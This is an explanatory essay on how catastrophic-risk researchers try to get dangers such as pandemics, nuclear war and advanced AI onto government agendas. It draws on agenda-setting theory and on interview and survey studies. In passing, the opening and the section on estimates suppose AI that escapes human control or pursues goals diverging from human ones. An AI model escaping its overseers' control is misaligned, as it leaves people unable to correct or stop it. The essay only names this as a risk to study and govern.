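# How researchers get catastrophic risks onto policy agendas, and what happens to attention after a crisis

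## Catastrophic risks, policy agendas and theories of attention

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could cause death and damage worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, very large volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Most people who study these dangers think governments do too little about them. Only governments can supply many of the remedies, such as treaties, stockpiles and safety laws, so researchers have to persuade officials. A researcher may believe that some event, unlikely in any given year, could kill hundreds of millions of people. The minister who could do something about it is busy with hospital waiting lists, a budget, a rail strike and last week's flood. These problems are far smaller, but they are happening now, and voters will notice if the minister neglects them.

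Political scientists have spent some fifty years studying how problems get onto policy agendas and why they drop off again. They mostly had crime, poverty, pollution and earthquakes in mind, not the end of civilisation. Their theories are still the best starting point because they give fairly specific predictions about the months and years after a crisis, when researchers on catastrophic risk often hope policymakers will listen to them.

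### What counts as catastrophic, and who studies it

Researchers have not agreed on how large a global catastrophe has to be. Sundaram and Mani (2025) set out the competing thresholds in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council. An early book by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation later proposed the death of a tenth of the world's population, which would now be about 800 million people. Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, which is ten times the Bostrom and Ćirković figure but only 5.4 per cent of humanity at the time, so it does not meet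 the 10 per cent threshold. COVID-19 falls far short of it. The Black Death meets it, but few other past events do, which leaves researchers with few precedents to show a minister.

An existential risk, the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk, is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such an outcome this century at about one in six, with about one in ten from AI whose goals diverge from human ones and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Ord described these estimates as very uncertain. Critics object that they are subjective judgements that make too little use of the evidence.

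The field is small. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" in the Scopus database up to 2024 and 131 on "global catastrophic risk", though much of the work appears in reports and online forums that such databases miss. Some of it comes from university centres such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Think tanks such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance work closer to policy. Some groups also campaign in public, including the Future of Life Institute and the older Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, with its yearly "Doomsday Clock". Governments mostly handle these dangers one hazard at a time, so hardly any official is responsible for the category as a whole. The United States is a partial exception, since a 2022 law requires national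 disaster planning to take global catastrophic risks into account.

### Salience, the agenda and policy

Salience is how prominent a problem is in the minds of the public, the media or officials, compared with other problems. The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously considering at a given time. Adopted policy here means a decision that somebody has funded and is carrying out. Greater salience does not always lead to adopted policy, though campaigners easily mistake one for the other. A newspaper can run a week of front pages on a pandemic threat without any committee taking up the subject, and a committee can hold hearings that lead to no law, or to a law that creates an office with no staff.

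News coverage does affect what legislators take up, though not in proportion to the amount of coverage. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared front-page stories in the *New York Times* with hearings in the US Congress from 1996 to 2006. More coverage of a topic was followed by more hearings on it, and each extra story was associated with a larger increase in hearings during a "media storm", a sudden and large surge in coverage. They explain this partly by the limits on hearings. Congress can hold only so many, and can't hold a fraction of one, so legislators ignore most signals until one becomes too strong to ignore, and then rush to follow each other. Walgrave and colleagues do not treat the press as an independent cause, since coverage is partly a proxy for the events behind it.

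Government activity follows public concern less closely as an issue moves from the agenda to a decision. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) compared Americans' answers to the Gallup question about the country's "most important problem" with nine kinds of government activity. The more an institution's procedures slowed an activity down, the less closely it followed what the public cared about. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) observe that school shootings in the United States capture attention and agenda space but do not often lead to policy change, because rival groups flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. They add that many laws passed after a disaster only send more money to existing programmes, without anyone examining whether those programmes work.

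### Streams and windows

Most later work on agendas starts from the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises this model as one in which problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide exist separately and combine unpredictably. In Kingdon's version, three "streams" run through government side by side.

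The problem stream consists of conditions that people think government should deal with. A bad condition becomes a problem only after somebody notices and interprets it. Officials notice conditions through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, or crises. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists may have been refining for years before anyone asked for them. The politics stream covers who is in power, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", meaning what elected officials believe the public wants.

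A policy window is a limited period in which attention, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, making change possible. Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who work to join a proposal to a problem when the window opens. Suppose a biosecurity specialist has drafted a rule requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but for years no minister reads it. Then a laboratory accident makes the news, and the government, which needs to look active, can use the draft. Without it, officials would write one from scratch while attention moved to something else.

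Kingdon's account therefore implies that the opening after a crisis is short and that the outcome depends heavily on work done before it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone has used them. Kingdon's account is less helpful on timing, because windows are much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict, and a researcher who prepares for one may wait a very long time.

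### The issue-attention cycle

Where Kingdon was interested in how things come together, the economist Anthony Downs had described how they fall apart. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public interest in a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

1. *Pre-problem.* The condition exists, often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
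2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Often after dramatic events, the public becomes frightened and at the same time confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. *Realising the cost.* People learn that a real remedy would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them.
4. *Decline.* Some people lose heart, some push the thought away because it threatens them, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
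5. *Post-problem.* The issue sits in limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the issue-attention cycle when only a minority suffers from it, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting to watch. Catastrophic risks are an extreme case of the first condition, because hardly anyone suffers from them between disasters.

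Downs wrote that in the last stage, after public interest has declined, the agencies and programmes that governments created during the burst of interest almost always persist, and the problem keeps a higher average level of attention than one the public never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created in the 1960s as part of the "War on Poverty". It still existed after poverty had faded as a central public issue, though its budget was too small for its task.

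Downs offered this as an observation, without measuring anything. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by coding 2,071 cases in which US federal bodies were founded, replaced or abolished between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. In the five areas where they reported a clear rise from before the peak to after it, activity was on average 66 per cent greater afterwards. These results support Downs, with some reservations. For welfare and transportation, which peaked in the 1960s, the only period after the peak is the 1970s, a busy time for federal reorganisation generally, and a reorganised agency is not necessarily an effective one. Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public realises the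 cost. If it acts before, the early enthusiasm has already produced offices and budgets that remain when people lose interest. If it acts after, there may be no such offices or budgets to outlast the public's interest.

### Long stability and short bursts of change

Punctuated-equilibrium theory, developed by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, tries to explain why most policies barely change for years while a few change drastically. A president or a legislature can deal with only a few issues at a time, so governments leave the rest to communities of specialists, who work on thousands of issues in parallel and out of public view. When one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. It depends on a favourable "policy image", a simple public idea of what the policy is for. American civilian nuclear power had a favourable image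 while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, and its monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage.

Inside a policy monopoly, pressure for change provokes counter-pressure, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. This is negative feedback. Occasionally an issue leaves the monopoly and reaches the top of government, where positive feedback can take over and each move makes the next more likely. Baumgartner and Jones explain in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* why a crisis can set this off. Politicians have little time, so they prefer issues on which something is likely to happen. Even if a disaster changes nobody's opinion of the problem, it may change politicians' estimates of whether their colleagues are ready to act, and that is enough to start a rush to take up the issue.

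US crime policy followed this pattern. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it as the main national problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in major cities. Congress passed a large crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Then the three measures stopped moving together, and crime policy was left to specialists again. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which of the three was the main cause.

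On this theory, most crises should change little, because existing arrangements absorb the shock. The few that break a monopoly should change a great deal, quickly. The new institutions remain after public concern fades, and Baumgartner and Jones suggest that they may be "the most important legacies of agenda access". Their mandates tend to be narrow, reflecting the side of the problem that people were focused on when legislators designed them. An agency set up after a natural pandemic, for example, might have no mandate to deal with an engineered one. Large changes can also happen without a disaster. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, where a slow build-up of small additions can cause a landslide, as can a single heavy blow. A prominent technical study can also sometimes start a rush among politicians.

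### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) defined the term more narrowly so that researchers could measure it. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

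The book covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, whose politics differed. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less visible effects, came when opinion on nuclear power had already polarised, and led to less policy change.

Birkland, who later measured how attention behaves after disasters, expects a policy window to stay open only briefly, roughly as long as the public and media focus on the event and the recovery. Lasting change can still follow, as it did in aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, contrast this with Downs's view, which is a little unfair because Downs also expected new institutions to survive. They are more persuasive when they argue that many disasters do not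 change the agenda, even though most raise attention. Windows seem to open more after repeated experience of a problem than after a single event.

Catastrophic risks don't fit the definition of a focusing event well. A worldwide disaster isn't confined to a definable area, and a pandemic builds up over weeks while experts watch, which is why DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense. But the definition includes events that only reveal a possible future harm, so a near miss can count. People who worry about AI use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger salient to the public and policymakers. For existential risks, a warning shot may be the only possible kind of focusing event, because nobody would be left to pass laws after extinction.

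### Three strategies and four questions

Researchers draw different practical conclusions from these theories. Some describe the risk in ordinary policy language, such as hospital capacity or infrastructure safety, and advance it among specialists and officials without alarming the public. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, they accept small adjustments to avoid having to win a fight at the top of government. Others state the extinction risk openly, hoping to change the policy image and force the issue onto the national agenda, but they risk the discouragement and boredom that Downs described. A third group applies Kingdon's lesson directly by preparing proposals for use after a crisis. This approach depends on a crisis that frightens governments but leaves them able to function. An organisation can try more than one of these approaches, but it is hard to combine a reputation for sober advice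 on hospital capacity with public warnings about human extinction.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If scientific warnings can move governments before any disaster, waiting for one is a serious mistake. The shorter public and media attention lasts after a crisis, the more finished a proposal has to be when the crisis happens. Whether a brief surge of attention is worth pursuing depends on the laws, budgets and agencies it leaves behind. And since the next crisis may well not involve the risk a given researcher studies, it also matters whether attention to one danger spreads to others or displaces them.

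## Why catastrophic risks are hard to communicate to policymakers

Most of the direct evidence on how policymakers see catastrophic risks comes from two sets of interviews. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. All worked on AI or biotechnology policy, some as civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others in companies and civil society groups. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted and asked them for introductions to others. This gave them access to some very senior people, but the sample is not representative, and several of their most interesting findings come from only one or two interviewees.

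The interviewees' views fall under four themes. Under *scepticism*, interviewees called existing arrangements inadequate, and several expected governments to improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019, one government adviser feared that the world would treat pandemics as the United States had treated terrorism before September 2001, and would see the need to prepare only when it was too late. *Realism* covers the constraints interviewees described, such as rivalry between states, turf battles and short-term incentives. *Influence* is the belief that a single official can still achieve something, often by choosing the right words early on. *Governance outside government* is the hope that scientists, funders, companies and investors will do some of what states don't.

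The other set of interviews is larger and concerns only biological dangers. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reports telephone interviews with 44 experts, conducted in 2017 for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They came from 11 countries and 19 disciplines, including microbiology, the history of plagues and security policy. The interviewers asked what a "global catastrophic biological risk" is, how to contain one, and how to talk about it persuasively. Most interviewees were people who might have to persuade a minister, rather than ministers, so what they said about ministers is largely second-hand.

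### A danger seen from a four-year term

Even a well-informed politician might do nothing about a catastrophic risk, because in most years it kills nobody. Suppose a danger has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing 80 million people, or about one per cent of humanity. That toll would meet the Bostrom and Ćirković threshold for a global catastrophe, but not the stricter ones. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year. A disease that killed that many people every year would have a charity, a research budget and questions in parliament, but this danger would, on average, kill nobody in 999 years out of 1,000.

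Suppose a disaster that would kill 80 million people has a 0.1 per cent chance of striking each year, and a programme would halve that chance. The programme would save an expected 40,000 lives a year, which would justify a very large budget. But within a four-year term, it would lower the chance of disaster only from about 0.4 to 0.2 per cent, so it would prevent a disaster in about one term out of 500. In the other 499, the politician would have spent money with nothing to show for it. Voters are unlikely to reward the politician even when the programme works, because they would see only that nothing happened.

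Each of twenty-five successive governments can leave the same danger to the next at little risk to itself, but over a century the chance of it striking is 9.5 per cent. Governments have even less incentive to act when most of the benefit goes to other countries. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world, a country of 80 million people would expect an average of 800 a year, and its government would pay for a programme that almost entirely benefited foreigners. A health-security official at the United Nations told Nathan and Hyams that governments' first obligation is to their own citizens, and that they would "be skewered" if they acted otherwise.

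All this assumes that everyone accepts the 0.1 per cent. Usually they don't. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field discussed below, list three well-known estimates for this century: Ord's one in six, Nick Bostrom's more than one in four, and an even chance from the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees was counting the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so the three do not even refer to the same event. For a single hazard, estimates that differ by a factor of ten in either direction would not be surprising. In the example they would give these results:

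| Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Chance in a four-year term | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 800,000 | 3.9% | 63% |

A finance minister who would rather not pay for precautions can pick the lowest estimate of the risk, and events during the minister's time in office will hardly ever prove it wrong. If an official thinks the highest and lowest estimates are equally likely to be right, four years without a catastrophe should lower the probability that the highest is right only from 50 to 49 per cent. With road deaths, by contrast, new figures each year correct a bad estimate. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that societies cannot learn from experience of them, and that uncertainty alone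 is a weaker reason.

### Bad incentives or too little time

In an interview, a senior epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams that bodies such as Public Health England and the US Centers for Disease Control find it very hard to get steady funding, because funders treat emergencies as unpredictable and out of the ordinary. A civil servant with experience of international bodies said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have no incentive to look at risk, and instead respond to member states' mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and agencies competing for the same budgets.

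One interviewee, who had moved from government research into civil society, gave the more forgiving explanation that lawmakers lack "bandwidth", meaning time and attention. The interviewee compared them to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing they have to do. None of the other 15 interviewees put it this way, but Nathan and Hyams concluded that governments neglect catastrophic risk partly by accident, because busy lawmakers overlook it.

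The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is mainly lack of time, a researcher who brings a short, finished proposal can make progress without changing anyone's political interests. One interviewee described doing this with a senior aide to a member of Congress. The aide had become persuaded that some aspects of catastrophic risk deserved more attention, although the member neither understood nor cared about them. The interviewee helped the aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on the ethics of the subject. If the problem is incentives, better briefings will not be enough, and Nathan and Hyams think change would need broad support from politicians or voters. They believe both problems exist, but interviews with 16 people cannot show which is larger. The 0.4 per cent would discourage even a politician with plenty of time. Small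 sums and technical rules may still get through, since voters never notice them.

### No department owns the risk

A minister who wanted to act would have trouble finding the right official to instruct. Schoch-Spana and colleagues point out that no organisation is responsible for protecting the human species as a whole. Even a single hazard can lack a department that takes responsibility for it within a government. An engineered pandemic would concern the ministries of health, science, defence and trade, and each could reasonably see it as mainly the others' responsibility.

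Departments also use different professional languages. The UN health-security official told Nathan and Hyams that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks exactly what that means and what return it will bring. The health ministry has no standard definition that a budget official would recognise. An expert in the Johns Hopkins interviews said that a treasury minister listing the big risks to jobs and wealth would not include health, though COVID-19 has presumably changed that.

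Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, note that responsible research frameworks, which research bodies use to review the ethics and social effects of new technology, do not cover catastrophic risk. Those who do cover it tend to treat it as a security matter.

Academics often suggest new institutions, such as a commissioner for future generations who must be consulted on legislation. These proposals hardly came up in the 2021 interviews. Several interviewees distrusted grand designs, and people working on a specific problem tended to move the conversation quickly from possible threats to the next achievable step. Nathan and Hyams were struck that the reforms their interviewees liked best were outside government, and wondered whether policymakers avoid reforming their own institutions. Habit can also work in favour of precaution.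 The UN official was asked why the International Health Regulations exist at all, given how short-sighted states are, and answered that people keep working on what is in front of them. A policy with staff and money becomes somewhat harder to drop, much as Downs observed of agencies founded during a burst of public interest.

### How people judge extinction

Even perfect institutions would not remove all of the difficulty, because people have trouble thinking about catastrophes. Wiener names three causes of neglect. People judge a risk by the examples they can remember, and they have none for a catastrophe that has never happened. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect psychologists call mass numbing. And the threat of punishment afterwards deters people less when the disaster might destroy the courts or leave nobody to sue.

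Many researchers in the field think extinction is far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for this in 1984 by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second destroys humanity's whole future.

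In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the population, and one that kills everyone. They then asked those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans chose the difference between 80 per cent and everyone, compared with 37 per cent of Oxford students.

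Other participants saw altered versions of the question. Among those reminded to consider the long-term consequences, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 50 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in the United States. Among those told that survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, the figures were 77 and 67 per cent. British participants were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. Schubert and colleagues infer that people ordinarily focus on the victims' deaths and suffering and give little thought to the future that would be lost.

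They then put the original question to people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, recruited largely through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 (86 per cent) found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. The group is tiny, but the gap between 86 per cent and about 20 per cent is too large to put down to chance. Campaigners who assume that everybody already sees extinction as uniquely bad are mistaken.

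It is less clear that this explains why governments spend so little, though Schubert and colleagues suggest it partly could. Someone who thinks the death of 80 per cent of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction still has good reason to want to prevent both. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about priorities more directly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In a survey of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 others ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

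Disbelief does not seem to explain why people don't give extinction top priority. The median American in the first survey put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent, close to the 6 per cent median in an earlier survey of 80 specialists. But the median participant said the chance would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to deserve top priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, half of the 1,000 participants began by considering a danger to a single city of a million people. This made the larger stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median probability they required for top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. However, their preferences did not change when they compared extinction with schools or hospitals. In the second, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event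 by its consequences, the calculation behind the 80,000 deaths above. Most passed the practice questions, but their priorities did not change, and their estimates of the chance of extinction fell.

These experiments did not include ministers, and the answers depended a good deal on how researchers asked the question. On the same scale, the average participant leaned slightly towards extinction prevention in the first experiment and slightly towards other issues in the second. Still, the results offer little support for the view that officials would act if only they understood expected values.

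### Definitions, labels and the fear of crying wolf

Experts who want to warn governments about catastrophic risks do not always agree on which risks count as catastrophic. When Schoch-Spana and colleagues asked experts for examples of global catastrophic biological risks, most named natural pandemics such as the Black Death or the 1918 influenza. Those who followed biotechnology closely thought an engineered pathogen was more likely to do permanent damage. Some included malaria and HIV, which kill millions of people but not all at once, and others included diseases of crops or bees. A historian cited syphilis in Hawaii, which lowered the birth rate for generations. One interviewee reserved the word "existential" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, while another counted the SARS outbreak as an example.

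Because of these differences, the advice an official gets depends on which specialist gives it. A specialist in natural outbreaks asks for better hygiene on poultry and pig farms, while a specialist in engineered ones asks for laboratory security and oversight of research. The interviewees agreed more about what to do once an outbreak has begun, because hospitals, vaccines and surveillance help whatever its origin.

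Two policymakers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed differed on whether to use labels like "global catastrophic risk". One said the term "scares" senior leaders and strikes officials who manage ordinary risks as "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to terms officials already use. The other hoped to be able, within three to five years, to tell a four-star general about working on existential risk without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams argue that the better choice depends on the purpose, since the phrase may hinder quiet work inside a ministry but help campaigners make the public aware of the whole category of risks.

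Some people in the Johns Hopkins interviews liked the precision of the biological version of the label, but more criticised it. People with experience of international health work said it would be hard to translate. Most of those who discussed how it would sound in poorer countries thought it would not resonate there, and one said it had "a certain first-world problem quality". Another said that parents whose children are dying of malaria or tuberculosis do not care whether an organisation is worried about pandemics. Most of those who raised the problem still wanted a serious effort to win these countries over. A little evidence suggests that people outside the West also worry about these risks. Coleman and colleagues surveyed 143 people in China, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 15 per cent. The difference from the American figure was not statistically significant.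 However, this was a small online sample from an industrial power, so it is weak evidence about countries such as Malawi or Bolivia.

A few of the Johns Hopkins experts worried that policymakers would see catastrophic risks as hopeless. One said that any policymaker facing an unlikely but enormous danger with no obvious remedy will give up and work on something else, because the problem is "in the way-too-hard category". Ordinary Americans seem more hopeful. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 92 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, and participants rated governments as the actors best able to do it. Officials may be more pessimistic because they would have to work out how to reduce the risk.

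Others feared that repeated warnings would earn the field a reputation for doom-mongering or "crying wolf". For rare events this is almost unavoidable. A researcher who correctly warns of a danger with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance has a 96 per cent chance of finishing a forty-year career without seeing it happen, and each year without it will look like evidence of exaggeration. The experts proposed conflicting remedies. Some wanted vivid stories of empty supermarket shelves, while others wanted calm figures for lost economic output. Many wanted to present catastrophic outbreaks as larger versions of familiar ones, but one objected strongly that governments will not fund a danger that sounds routine. A similar objection was that this approach is like preparing for "a rainy day in Florida" when a major hurricane is coming.

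### Scientists who would rather not get involved

Officials might find a warning more convincing if it came from the people building the technology. For a 2022 study, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 AI and biotechnology researchers, four-fifths of them in the United States and the rest in the European Union. They found an "engineering mindset", a strong preference for working out how things function over arguing about rules. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and wished they didn't have to think about it at all. A computer scientist said that colleagues know someone will have to build the laws and institutions to control what they are making, but see this as "somebody else's job".

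The researchers accepted that experts must help govern their own fields, partly because nobody else seemed to be doing it. One biologist complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". They said so few scientists take part mostly because of money and careers. Technical work pays far better than policy work, and one researcher described specialists leaving Washington for California for that reason. They also thought norms mattered. A few said effective altruism kept people interested in governance, and some expected scientific culture to change quickly after a prominent disaster.

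Many interviewees saw themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues, and they often had the most to say about a neighbouring field. According to Nathan and Hyams, when a technology is new and still easy to steer, the scientists with direct influence over it tend to ignore how it should be steered, while those who take an interest work in neighbouring fields and lack that influence. A minister is therefore likely to hear about a risk from someone whom the leading specialists can dismiss as an outsider. Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that scientists may instead care more about policy than they let on to one another. The interviews also predate the present generation of AI systems, and opinion among AI researchers may have changed a good deal since.

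Some scientists stay silent about a risk because publicizing it could make it worse. One interviewee warned that announcing a highly destructive and accessible technology will make people want to explore it, and that the instructions for building it become clearer as it gets more attention. Researchers call this an information hazard. Especially in biology, responsible scientists may leave out the details that would make a warning convincing.

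Specialists in catastrophic risk are concentrated in a few places. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning the subject grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but that most of the research comes from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors wrote much of it. Officials in most other countries would have few local specialists to consult.

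### Values inside the risk claims

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres for the study of existential risk, argue that the field's leading texts build a particular moral outlook into what look like scientific claims. They call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. The first, transhumanism, is that there is value in moving beyond the present human form. The second, total utilitarianism, is that we should aim for the greatest sum of well-being, counting people who might exist in future. The third, strong longtermism, is that effects on the far future should determine at least some decisions.

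Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which humanity's prospects are destroyed if it permanently fails to reach and keep "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. They point out that, by this definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. Ord's later definition refers only to humanity's "long-term potential", but they think it hides the same values instead of removing them, because somebody still has to decide what that potential is.

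Cremer and Kemp say this affects the advice governments receive. Ord regards AI as the largest existential risk and recommends research into making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp ask why the obvious alternative, delaying or stopping its development, gets so little attention. They suspect that people who expect technology to bring a splendid future are reluctant to halt it. They also distrust expected-value calculations where the probabilities are doubtful. If the future is imagined to contain enough lives, almost any chance of saving it outweighs everything else. The standard illustration is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but if the promise is large enough, handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value. They add that a figure such as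 one in six looks more scientific to the public than the method behind it warrants.

Before Cremer and Kemp's paper, *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) had already raised the concern that "existential catastrophe" can be both a description and a value judgement. Cremer wrote in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish their paper and whether it would cost them and their institutions funding. Some readers praised the paper and offered to pay for more criticism like it. Others replied that they had worked on extinction risk for years without any attachment to transhumanism or the far future, and saw it as the extreme end of ordinary public health and safety work. Another reply was that engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI are plausible priorities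 under many moral views, so the founders' philosophy makes little practical difference.

That last reply is right about a good deal. The 80,000 people expected to die in the earlier example would be people alive at the time, and nobody needs a theory about posthuman descendants to want to prevent their deaths. Cremer and Kemp themselves call the study of global catastrophes vital, and accept that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. The reply is a weaker answer to Cremer and Kemp when researchers rank one danger above another, or choose between making a technology safer and not building it. Those choices can depend on how much weight one gives to the distant future and to technological progress, and an official is entitled to know which parts of the advice rest on evidence and which on the adviser's hopes for humanity.

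## Translating the risk into ordinary policy language

Many researchers avoid arguments about the far future by asking officials for things the officials might want anyway. For example, they might ask a health minister for a laboratory that can identify new viruses quickly. The minister already has a duty to control infectious disease, a budget for it, and staff who know how to spend the money. People who favour this strategy believe that officials act on dangers that fit their existing categories, budgets and duties, and rarely act on others, however large.

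Researchers have good reason to present catastrophic risks in ordinary policy terms. Making extinction a top political priority would mean changing what voters care about, which even a lesson in expected values failed to do in experiments by Coleman and colleagues. Changing a line in a hospital plan only requires a few people to agree, and a permanent programme can keep its money after the public has lost interest. Routine measures may also be the right ones, since many of the experts whom Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed thought a country would fight a catastrophic outbreak with the same staff and systems it uses for ordinary ones. If they are right, researchers give up very little by asking only for ordinary measures.

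### How to ask

Schoch-Spana and colleagues based their recommendations on these interviews and on conversations with people who had warned about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. They suggest using "pandemic" to refer to all biological catastrophes. Most people know the word, and it covers both the next influenza pandemic, which is certain to come, and an engineered virus that may never appear. But the word makes most people think of influenza, and the researchers warn that a society that thinks only about natural diseases could be slow to defend itself against an engineered one.

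They also advise against leading with the worst case, which can make an audience feel helpless. They prefer "middle-of-the-road scenarios" that are grave but manageable, and they want every warning to come with a remedy. One interviewee thought even a bad remedy was useful because it gets a discussion going. Campaigners for defences against bioterrorism worked this way, describing what an attack would do to a politician's own district and then offering solutions. It is unclear how much they achieved. By Schoch-Spana and colleagues' own account, the campaigners struggled to convince policymakers until letters containing anthrax disrupted the US government in 2001.

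Interviewees most often advised stressing co-benefits, the gains that a precaution brings whether or not the catastrophe happens. In the earlier example, a disaster with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance would kill 800,000 people in a country of 80 million. Halving that chance would save an expected 400 lives a year, but the benefit would almost always be invisible. Suppose the programme is disease surveillance, which also saves 300 people a year by catching ordinary outbreaks early. After a four-year term the minister can point to 1,200 lives saved, and the programme is much more likely to keep its funding in the next budget. Several interviewees thought co-benefits were essential for persuading poorer countries, where better health systems would help against malaria and cholera straight away.

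The description of the danger should also change with the audience. Finance ministries want to know about lost output and jobs. Interviewees suggested stressing to security officials that a pandemic could destabilise borders or even start a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Several thought these officials were natural allies because they are used to thinking about worst cases. Health workers respond to more practical points. One American practitioner had recruited local colleagues by showing them how useful their everyday equipment and skills would be in a disaster. Advocates of food resilience, meaning the ability to feed people after a nuclear war or a huge eruption has dimmed the sun, present it as climate adaptation, food independence or technological innovation.

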